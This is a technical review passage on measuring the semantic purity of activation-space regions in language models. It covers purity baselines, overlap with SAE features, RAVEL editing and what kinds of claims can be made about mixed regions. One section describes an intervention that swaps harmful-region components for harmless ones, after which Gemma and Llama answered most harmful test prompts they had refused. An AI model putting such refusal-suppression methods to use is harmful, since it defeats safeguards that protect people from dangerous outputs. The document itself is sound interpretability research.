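A region that researchers find on every run can still contain several unrelated kinds of token. Its semantic purity is the share of its tokens that have the region's most common label. This score can depend as much on the choice of labels as on the region itself.

### Calculating purity

The same region can have a different purity depending on how the labels are defined. Suppose a region contains 100 tokens, of which 60 are colour words, 25 are names of fruits and 15 are unrelated words. If "colour" and "fruit" are separate labels, the region's purity is 0.60. If a single label covers both, it is 0.85. If every colour has its own label and no colour accounts for more than ten tokens, "fruit" becomes the most common label and the purity is 0.25.

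*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) measures the purity of a partition as the fraction of items that carry the most common label in their region. It applies this measure to groups of SAE features, using four labels: symbols, letters, digits and mixed. These labels are so coarse that a group of features for colour words, fruit names and legal terms would have a purity of 1, because all of these words are made of letters.

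Dividing by N gives large regions more weight. Suppose nine regions have ten members each and a purity of 1, while a tenth has 910 members and a purity of 0.4. The plain average over regions is 0.94, but the weighted purity is 0.45, which better describes the region of a randomly chosen activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found a similar problem with averages over SAE features. The features that contributed most to the activations were less interpretable, so giving every feature equal weight made the SAEs look better than they were.

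### Why small regions look pure

Purity tends to rise as regions shrink, even if the regions have nothing to do with the labels. An online textbook from Stanford NLP points out that purity is 1 if every item has its own cluster. The table shows the average purity if each member randomly gets one of two equally common labels.

| Members in the region | Average purity by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
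| 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.54 |

A purity of 0.75 is therefore no better than chance in regions of two items but very unlikely by chance in a region of 100. Uneven label frequencies raise the chance level further. If 80 percent of all tokens carry the label "other", even a very large random region will have a purity of about 0.80. A fair baseline is the purity of the same regions after the labels are shuffled among all the items.

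*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) assigns each activation to one entry in a learned codebook and compares the purity of the entries with a random baseline. Purity was above the baseline in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The effect was clearest in RoBERTa, which had already been fine-tuned to predict the labels. Many entries had a purity of exactly 1, but an entry with one or two members can easily reach 1 by chance. Counting the perfect entries that remain after shuffling would show how many are meaningful.

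Purity also doesn't penalize splitting a concept across several regions, so some researchers use measures that do. Rumbelow used the adjusted Rand index in her experiment with prompts such as "40 (blue) red". The index measures how well two groupings agree on which items belong together, with 1 for exact agreement and about 0 for chance. She compared her regions with two labellings of the prompts, one by the final colour and one by the ordered pair of colours.

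| Regions | Agreement with final colour | Agreement with colour pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

Dividing the prompts into three regions agrees best with one labelling, and dividing them into seven agrees best with the other. With 29 regions, agreement is poor under both labellings because prompts that belong together are split across regions, although purity could still be high.

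Researchers can also compare labellings without drawing borders between regions. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) finds each activation's nearest neighbours and calculates the share that have the same label. It repeats this for rival labellings of the same activations, such as the dataset a token came from and its part of speech, and balances the categories so that common ones don't dominate. The share that would match by chance can still differ between labellings. It would be about 8 percent with 12 equally common parts of speech and 25 percent with four equally common topics.

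None of this shows whether reproducible regions are purer than others. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable SAE features were easier to interpret, but the result may not carry over to regions. Rumbelow's D, which predicts whether a region will recur, favours regions with many members, which can include more unrelated ones. She gives the example of a grammatical region that contains many kinds of token. Her five rebuilt partitions would be enough to test whether reproducibility and purity are related, if their members were labelled.

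### Overlap with SAE features

SAE features provide categories that no researcher had to choose in advance. Rumbelow compared these features with her region directions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. She listed up to 100 tokens whose activations were most similar to each direction, and up to 100 tokens on which each SAE feature was most active. She measured the overlap between a direction's list and a feature's list with F1, which is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the combined length of the lists. For example, two lists of 100 that share 30 tokens have an F1 of 0.30.

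She then found the best-matching SAE feature for each region. With region means, the average F1 was between 0.30 and 0.34 in partitions ranging from 203 to 20,295 regions, and between 11 and 20 percent of regions had a strong match (F1 above 0.5). Exemplars gave similar or slightly lower figures. When features were matched to regions instead, 6.7 percent of SAE features had a strong match in the finest partition and 0.3 percent in the coarsest.

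The overlap is well above chance, since two random lists of 100 from several hundred thousand tokens would usually share none. But most regions do not correspond one-to-one with SAE features. This may be because a region mixes several features, or because the SAE has split one concept into several features, in which case the region could match the concept better than any one of those features does.

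The lists could also differ even if the concepts are the same. If a region direction and an SAE feature both respond to 5,000 colour words but rank them differently, their top 100 may barely overlap. Rumbelow also compiled the region lists without checking which region each token belonged to, so the test compares directions rather than the contents of regions. She warns that low overlap does not show that either method misses concepts the other finds.

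### Changing one attribute alone

If a region stood for one attribute, a researcher should be able to use it to change that attribute without changing others, as the RAVEL tasks require. Rumbelow tried this with her partition of 203 regions, again replacing each activation with its projection onto its region's direction. The edits scored only 0.05 to 0.06 for changing the chosen attribute and about 0.5 for preserving the others, even though an edit that did nothing would preserve them all. The overall score, which averages the two, was 0.28 to 0.29.

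These regions therefore provide almost no control over individual attributes. We would expect this if each region contains many kinds of entity, which is likely when only 203 regions cover all text. Rumbelow did not report RAVEL scores for finer partitions, which might do better. Shafran and colleagues scored much higher on RAVEL tasks, but their scores did not depend on dividing the space into regions. The RAVEL results are therefore good evidence against using Rumbelow's coarse regions to edit attributes, but little evidence about the purity of regions in general.

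### Broad and narrow regions

Shafran and colleagues used a language model to classify a sample of regions from each of their Gaussian mixtures as broad or narrow. For each region, the model read 25 texts that the region's Gaussian made especially probable. A narrow region contains one token or a repeated phrase, while a broad region covers many different tokens within a theme, such as film genres. Three people classified 29 of the regions and agreed completely with one another and with the model.

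One narrow region in Gemma-2-2B contains the word "developing", and its internal directions promote words about symptoms, countries and drug development. If 40 of its tokens came from texts about symptoms, 35 from texts about countries and 25 from texts about drugs, its purity would be 1 when labelled by word but 0.40 when labelled by topic. By contrast, a broad region for rooms and venues has one topic but many words, and its directions lead towards theatres, casinos and restaurants.

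Regions in Gemma tended to be narrow, and more so in larger mixtures. Most regions in Llama-3.1-8B were broad, even in the mixture with 32,000 regions. Shafran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token and Llama's mainly by meaning. A comparison of purity would therefore favour Llama if it were based on topics and Gemma if it were based on words.

They also classified the directions inside each region as semantic or syntactic. This was much harder to judge, and agreement among people averaged only 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So the finding that narrow regions vary more in syntax and broad ones more in meaning is less secure than the distinction between broad and narrow regions.

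Almost every region had a theme, but the procedure would miss many regions that had more than one. Annotators could accept a theme that appeared in most of the texts. In a sample of 25 from the region of colours and fruits, about 15 would be colour words, enough for the label "colour". The sample also favoured texts with the highest probability under the Gaussian, so it may have left out members near the border. Another language model prompt asked for a description of each region but required a single interpretation. Black and colleagues' claim that most clusters of polytopes have one meaning has a similar weakness, because it also rests on reading examples.

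A pure region may also contain only part of a concept. In one group of neighbouring regions, some covered happiness and others surprise, and together they covered emotions. To measure how common this is, Shafran and colleagues asked a language model whether the three nearest neighbours of each of 670 regions shared that region's theme. At least one neighbour did for 61 percent of regions, at least two for 36 percent, and all three for 20 percent.

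The researchers did not report how often randomly chosen regions would appear to share a theme, so it is hard to tell how much of the apparent similarity comes from the regions being neighbours. But the examples show why purity needs a second measure alongside it, the share of a concept's occurrences that fall in the region. If colour words were split evenly among ten regions that contained nothing else, every region would be perfectly pure, but none would represent colour as a whole.

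### Harmful and harmless prompts

The clearest evidence for pure regions comes from Rumbelow's comparison of Gemma with Llama. She partitioned harmful and harmless prompts without using labels, then counted the harmful prompts in regions that contained no harmless ones. This criterion is stricter than high purity, since a single harmless prompt disqualifies a region.

The separation was incomplete before instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to answer requests and often to refuse harmful ones. In Gemma-2-2B, between 2 and 23 percent of harmful prompts were in regions that contained only harmful prompts, depending on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was between 23 and 53 percent at layers 10 to 14 and 18 percent at the last layer. When Rumbelow shuffled the labels but kept the regions, the shares fell almost to zero, so small regions containing only harmful prompts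 by chance do not explain the result.

After tuning, the share reached 99 percent in Gemma and 100 percent in Llama at the layers where separation was best. At those layers, all but six of Gemma's 162 regions and all but two of Llama's 161 contained only harmful or only harmless prompts. Gemma's harmful regions averaged about 31 prompts. If harmful and harmless prompts were equally likely to fall in any region, the chance that a region of that size would contain only harmful prompts is less than one in a billion.

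Tuned models tended to have more regions, which could make it easier to separate harmful prompts from others. Rumbelow therefore compared layers with similar numbers of regions. In the original Llama, 38 percent of harmful prompts were in regions containing only harmful prompts, compared with 87 percent in the tuned model, although the layers had 59 and 65 regions respectively. The difference in Gemma was smaller but in the same direction.

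The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so differences in vocabulary could also explain the separation. As a baseline, Rumbelow represented each prompt by its words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to distinctive ones, and grouped the prompts into 161 clusters. Only 27 percent of the harmful prompts were in clusters that contained only harmful prompts.

This baseline rules out a simple grouping by vocabulary, but the datasets may also differ in style or subject. A harder test would include harmless prompts about dangerous subjects, such as questions about the history of explosives or how to store poisons safely. If these fell in the same regions as the harmful requests, "dangerous subject" would be a better label for those regions than "harmful request".

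The increase after tuning also has more than one possible explanation. The partitions use only each prompt's final token, which is part of the chat formatting, and the original models had not learned to use that formatting. Tuning may have taught the models to distinguish harmful requests, or to gather information they already had into the final token. Building partitions from other tokens in the same prompts would help to show which.

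### A clean label and mixed behaviour

Even a wholly harmful region does not determine whether the model answers a prompt. Llama answered 78 of the harmful prompts, 75 of them in wholly harmful regions. Gemma answered 34, 32 of them in such regions. Llama answered 68 prompts that Gemma refused, all in wholly harmful Llama regions.

If these counts cover all 1,176 harmful prompts, Llama answered 6.6 percent of them overall and 6.4 percent of those in wholly harmful regions. For Gemma the figures are 2.9 and 2.7 percent. So if a prompt is already known to be harmful, knowing that it lies in a wholly harmful region barely helps predict whether the model will answer it.

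Knowing which particular region a prompt falls in could be more useful. Gemma refused every prompt in 23 of its 37 harmful regions, and Llama did so in 52 of its 91. Llama's other 39 harmful regions had 75 answered prompts, about two per region, so they must contain both refused and answered prompts unless they are very small. A region with both has a purity of 1 when labelled by the input and less than 1 when labelled by the response.

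Rumbelow suggests that refusal fails after the model has represented the prompt as harmful. Her results fit this explanation, and they show at least that harmful and harmless prompts remain separated when refusal fails. The models may also have answered prompts they represented as less serious, and the label "harmful" may be too coarse to reveal the difference. Grading the prompts by severity would help to check this.

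### Three explanations of a mixed region

A region could have low purity because it is too coarse. The region of colours and fruits might contain one cluster of colours and another of fruits, which a smaller distance threshold would separate. Rumbelow's experiment with pairs of colours shows this happening. However, finer regions do not isolate every property, as the example of colour, language and role illustrated.

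The labels could also differ from the model's own categories. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs. Under this definition, the inputs that activate an SAE feature form a concept, and the feature has several meanings only relative to the concepts people have words for.

Zhang and colleagues tested 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on the first letters of tokens. For each letter, they found the most selective feature that was active on at least 70 percent of the tokens beginning with it. The tokens that activated the feature closely matched the letter in only 5 percent of cases. One feature for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". They describe its concept as roughly "the letter near the start", so the feature is mixed under the label "begins with b" but may be much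 purer under a different one.

A label invented after the fact can make any group look pure, since every group is pure under the label "things in this group". A new label should therefore predict which other inputs belong. Even a label that passes this test can mislead if the test is too easy. One rule for the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 over the whole vocabulary. The researchers found no description that fully captured these features.

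Zhang and Wang explain how a test can miss a second meaning. They imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample of text will probably mention neither, so testing on it would not reveal that an explanation mentioning only Socrates is incomplete. They also note that the test's result depends on how finely the researcher divides concepts, which texts are used, and which language models write and judge the explanation.

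Finally, a region could group inputs by what comes next. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so it may treat different texts alike if they have the same continuation. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "She left Rome and flew to" could both lead to "Paris". A region that grouped such texts would look mixed if a researcher labelled them by topic, but pure if the labels were the model's predictions. The language basins that Finlayson and colleagues found in Llama would also look mixed by topic, because they separate texts by output language.

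The harmful prompts are evidence against this explanation in one case. If their regions reflected only whether the model was about to refuse, the prompts it answered should have been in different regions from the ones it refused.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could test all three explanations on the same region. They would first split it with a smaller distance threshold and compare the result with random splits into groups of the same sizes. If the smaller threshold separated colours from fruits much better than the random splits did, the original region was too coarse.

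To find out whether the problem lies in the labels, researchers could have a person or language model write a new description from half of the region's members, then test whether it distinguishes the other half from nearby activations outside the region. The new description should do this better than both the original label and a description written the same way for a random group of the same size. Sampling from inside the region and just outside it would avoid the problem of rare triggers that Zhang and Wang describe.

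To test whether a region groups activations by what comes next, researchers could label each activation with the model's most probable next token and compare the region's purity with a shuffled baseline. Topic and next token are often correlated, so they would also need to compare pairs of texts on the same topic with different predictions against pairs on different topics with the same prediction. If the pairs with the same prediction shared a region much more often than the pairs with the same topic, the region would depend more on the predicted token than on the topic. Repeating the test at several layers would show whether the effect grows towards the end of the model, where the activation has to determine the prediction.

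More than one explanation could be true of the same region. A region could also fail all three tests, with no finer clusters, no description that predicts its members and no common continuation. It would then appear mixed, even if researchers could reliably find it again.

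## What an explanation can claim about a stable but mixed region

If a region is stable but no single concept fits its members, researchers could discard it as uninterpretable, or keep it because it may still help them predict what the model will do. A region can be both uninterpretable and useful for prediction, because these are different claims about it.

### Three kinds of claim

A membership claim is that the network or the analysis treats certain inputs alike because their activations fall in the same region. A functional claim is that being in the region makes the model do something, such as predict an adjective or refuse a request. A content claim is that the region represents a particular concept. If a region contains activations for both colour words and fruit names, this undermines the claim that it represents colour, but membership and functional claims about it can still be true.

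Reproducibility and distance-structure stability support membership claims. If two texts share a region in every rebuild, or stay close together when researchers use only half the coordinates, their grouping is unlikely to be an accident of the analysis. Neither result involves the model's output, so neither supports a functional claim.

Output stability supports functional claims, but low sensitivity at every point does not guarantee that outputs stay similar across a wide region. If a step of length 1 never moves the output by more than 0.05, two activations 40 apart can have outputs that differ by 2. Nonaka's definition of a plateau prevents this drift by requiring every output in the region to lie within a distance r of one reference output, so any two outputs differ by at most 2r.

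None of these measurements uses a region's label. Changing the label from "houses" to "colours" leaves every stability score the same, so the scores, even combined, are not evidence for one label over the other. Stability may still make it more likely that some concept fits the region, as it seems to for SAE features, but deciding which concept fits takes other evidence.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between information that researchers can read from a network and information that the network uses. It cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from signals in many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

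They also warn that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Briefly silencing one area of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream areas, so its effect doesn't isolate the role of the silenced area.

### Good separation with little effect

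Rumbelow's intervention on harmful prompts shows that a membership claim can be well supported even when the functional claim is weak. Her regions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost completely in the tuned models. She took the part of each activation that could be written as a combination of the harmful regions' means and replaced it with the corresponding part of the average harmless region. Before the swap, Gemma and Llama answered none of the 32 harmful test prompts. With the swap at layer 14, Gemma answered 28 and Llama 29.

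The same swap worked much less well at the layers where the regions separated the prompts best. Gemma answered only 22 percent of the prompts with the swap at layer 18, and Llama answered 16 percent with it at layer 17. One possible explanation is that those layers come too late to change the decision to refuse. Whatever the reason, researchers cannot infer from clean separation that changing a region's contribution will change the model's behaviour.

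### Two prompts about a house

The prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in" illustrate the difference between the claims. Janiak and colleagues found a sharp jump in the model's output between the two prompts' activations, but they did not map either region or test a label for it, so this example goes beyond their experiment.

The jump is evidence that the two prompts fall in different regions, but it does not show which other prompts share a region with either of them.

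Replacing only the final activation changed the top prediction from "quiet" to "a", which directly supports the functional claim for this pair. But the claim "this region makes the model predict 'quiet'" would probably be false in another context. After "The soup was very", for example, a model is more likely to predict "hot". The broader claim "this region makes the model predict an adjective" could be true in both contexts.

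For the content claim, a label about houses cannot distinguish the regions because both prompts are about the same house. A label about the expected next word can distinguish them, since an adjective is likely after "very" and an article after "in", but so can the label "texts ending in 'very'". Two more prompts would help to decide between these two labels.

| Prompt | About a house | Ends in "very" | Adjective likely next |
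|---|---|---|---|
| The house at the end of the street was very | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The house at the end of the street was in | Yes | No | No |
| The soup was extremely | No | No | Yes |
| They had met in this very | No | Yes | No |

If the soup prompt shared a region with the first prompt and the meeting prompt did not, the label about the next word would fit better. The opposite result, which is quite possible after only one layer, would favour the label about the last word. The earlier words also affect the output, so researchers should insert all four activations into the same context before comparing them.

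### Responses to a mixed region

Splitting a mixed region makes sense if the model treats its parts differently. For example, colours and fruits may lead to different predictions, which a region containing both would hide. But a finer partition can divide a single concept. Zhang and Wang describe a similar problem in SAEs, which they call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" (316 tokens) and another on possessive words such as "whose" (57 tokens), with only 7 tokens in common.

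The two features nevertheless had similar effects. When Zhang and Wang added either feature's direction to activations where neither feature was active, the logit for the word "aim" rose by about 0.6 on average. A researcher who read only the example texts would see two clear meanings but miss the similar effect. Regions can divide a concept in the same way, so researchers who split a region should check whether the model responds differently to the parts.

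Another response is to label the region by its dominant property, as Rumbelow does. This keeps the number of regions manageable, and a rough label may be enough for someone searching for a topic. But the label "colour" would be wrong for 40 of the 100 members of the earlier region of colours and fruits, and such labels can miss weaker properties.

Comparing a region with its neighbours could recover these weaker properties. Rumbelow suggests subtracting the nearest neighbours from a region's mean and finding the vocabulary tokens closest to the remainder, but has not tested the idea. In the earlier colour example, subtracting the English noun for "red" from its French equivalent gives

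(3 red + 2 French + 1 noun) − (3 red + 2 English + 1 noun) = 2 French − 2 English.

A mixed region can be described by how it differs from its neighbours. Suppose a region represents the French noun for "red". Subtracting a neighbour that represents the English noun for "red" leaves the difference in language, but subtracting one that represents the French noun for "blue" leaves only a difference in colour. The description therefore depends on the choice of neighbours, and rebuilding the partition could change it even if the region hardly moved. It also applies only locally, because a property that separates a region from its neighbours may be common elsewhere in the space.

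Researchers could instead explain a concept with a group of regions. In the colour example, red would correspond to 20 of the 200 regions. This avoids forcing one label onto one region, but it makes explanations too easy to find. The 200 regions can form 2²⁰⁰ different groups, and if the regions are small enough, some group will match almost any set of recorded activations. A group is informative only if researchers choose it by a rule fixed beforehand or it correctly predicts where new examples will fall.

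McCoy and colleagues propose an alternative for concepts that combine in regular ways. They approximate an activation as

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where each f is a vector for an item, such as a word, and each r is a vector for its role, such as subject or object. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and W and b convert the sum into an activation. For 1,000 words and five roles, the formula needs 1,005 such vectors, while a separate region for each word in each role would take 5,000 regions.

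Replacing a network's activations with these approximations barely changed its behaviour. McCoy and colleagues made a network treat "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as if it were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer" by editing the role of "clever". The method also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, although they had fitted it without any such sentences. A partition built from the same sentences would have had no region for "scientist" as a subject. However, a partition does not require researchers to propose the words and roles in advance, which may be difficult in areas with a less clear structure than grammar or arithmetic.

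Finally, researchers can drop the concept label and keep a functional description, such as "activations here lead the model to predict an adjective." Finlayson and colleagues used basins to steer Llama from English to Chinese without needing to know which topics each basin contained. A functional description may be enough for control, and it avoids claiming more than the evidence supports. But it does not explain which properties of a text put its activation in the region, so researchers would have to run the model on a new text before they could apply the description to it.

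### Whether there is a correct set of units

The choice between these responses would be easier if a network had one correct set of units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units consists of smaller ones). If canonical units existed and each stood for one concept, a mixed region would be an error to correct.

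Leask and colleagues tested SAEs against this standard. To check completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. In one pair of GPT-2 SAEs, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 features had no close counterpart among the smaller SAE's 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features generally improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the smaller SAE had been missing information.

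To test whether the features of a large SAE were atomic, a second SAE was trained on its 49,152 feature directions. The second SAE described each direction as a sum of a few others. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of a feature's parts picked out the feature from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

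SAEs are trained with a penalty on the sum of their feature values, which helps explain why they learn combined features. Suppose an activation consists of 1 unit of blue and 1 unit of square, in perpendicular directions. With separate features, the sum is 2. A single "blue square" feature rebuilds the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the combined feature, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

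The second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions, which leaves open the possibility of canonical units. Science, fame and German would also describe Max Planck, so whatever distinguishes Einstein may be partly in the other 45 percent. The size of the second SAE was also a choice, and its parts may not be atomic either. Leask and colleagues accept that they have not identified canonical units and are unsure whether any exist. They advise researchers to try SAEs of several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

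Regions have this problem too, because the borders of Rumbelow's regions depend on the data order and the distance threshold. Polytopes come closer to being canonical because the weights fix their borders, together they cover the whole space, and dividing one would separate activations to which the network applies the same linear function. Yet Black and colleagues did not expect a single polytope to represent a concept, so units could be canonical in a geometric sense without supporting any claims about what they represent.

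Zhang and Wang argue that explanations need distinct concepts to map to distinct units, since otherwise a researcher cannot tell which concept made a unit active. They also require that no two units represent the same concept, that the units cover every concept, that every unit is used, and that only a few units are active at once.

A partition meets the last two requirements because each region has at least one member and each activation belongs to exactly one region. But it cannot meet the others if concepts overlap. A French word for "red" should activate both a unit for French and a unit for red, and a partition allows only one. Treating "French and red" as a single concept would keep the units distinct, but it would split red across many of them.

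Defenders of regions can reply that this demand, like a purity score, depends on a list of concepts that researchers choose. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that researchers must first fix the level of detail. They also say their criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal claims, which also depend on how later layers use a unit.

Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Researchers should state precisely what they want to explain, then test whether neighbouring levels of description explain it equally well. For example, they could compare a region with a single direction and with a group of regions. This approach does not require canonical units, but it leaves open how many alternatives to test and how much better one unit must be than another to justify choosing it. Unless researchers decide both in advance, they could keep changing the unit until their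 preferred explanation worked.

### Testing a region-based explanation

The test should begin with a fixed region and a fixed label. Researchers would record the layer and the method and settings used to draw the region's borders, then write the label using only part of the data. They also need a rule for deciding whether the label applies to a text. For the label "an adjective is likely next", people could judge from the text alone. If researchers used the model's own prediction instead, the label would only restate the model's output.

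Next, they would test the label on members not used to write it and on non-members close to the boundary. Distant non-members make the test too easy, since almost any label can distinguish "The house was very" from a page of computer code. The non-members should come from real texts, because an interpolated activation has no text to label. With equal numbers of members and non-members, a label that fits everything, such as "houses" in the example, would be only 50 percent accurate.

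Barez and colleagues measure an explanation's usefulness by how much it improves people's predictions. If people correctly predicted whether a text belonged to the region for 60 of 100 texts without the label and 85 with it, the improvement would be 25 percentage points. A label that improves these predictions could support a content claim, but researchers would still need to show that the model uses the property the label describes.

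For this, researchers would first use the label to predict how the output will change when an activation crosses the region's boundary. They would then move activations across the boundary in both directions and compare the results with those of equally large moves that stay inside the region. In the house example, the probability of an adjective should fall when an activation leaves the region and rise when one enters it.

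The intervention should also have little effect on unrelated behaviour. Barez and colleagues calculate specificity by dividing the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the total size of the effects on all behaviours tested. If the probability of an adjective changed by 0.6 and three control measures changed by 0.05 each, specificity would be 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. Hu and colleagues note that later layers can compensate for a disturbance, so a weak effect on the target behaviour would not rule out the explanation.

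The last comparison is with a control region with a similar number of members, a similar spread and a label written by the same procedure. Researchers would move activations across its boundary by the same distance and measure the same outputs. If this changed the probability of an adjective just as much, the original result would not support a special role for the chosen region.

Rumbelow's experiment shows why the control has to match the intervention closely. Removing the harmful component at layer 14 without replacing it led Llama to answer 34 percent of the harmful prompts, while removing the same number of random directions left the figure at zero. In Gemma, the figure stayed at zero after both kinds of removal. Removing random directions is a matched control for removing the harmful component, but the much larger effects came from swapping in a harmless component. A closer control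 for the swap would insert harmless components along random directions and change each activation by the same amount.

If the label predicts membership but crossing the boundary has no special effect, researchers can describe what the members share but have no evidence that the model uses the region. If crossing the boundary changes the output as predicted but the label doesn't predict which new texts fall in the region, they should keep the functional description and drop the concept label. A content claim requires both results, and both must be stronger than those from the control region. Barez and colleagues admit that cut-offs for success may have little theoretical basis, so researchers should choose them before seeing the results.
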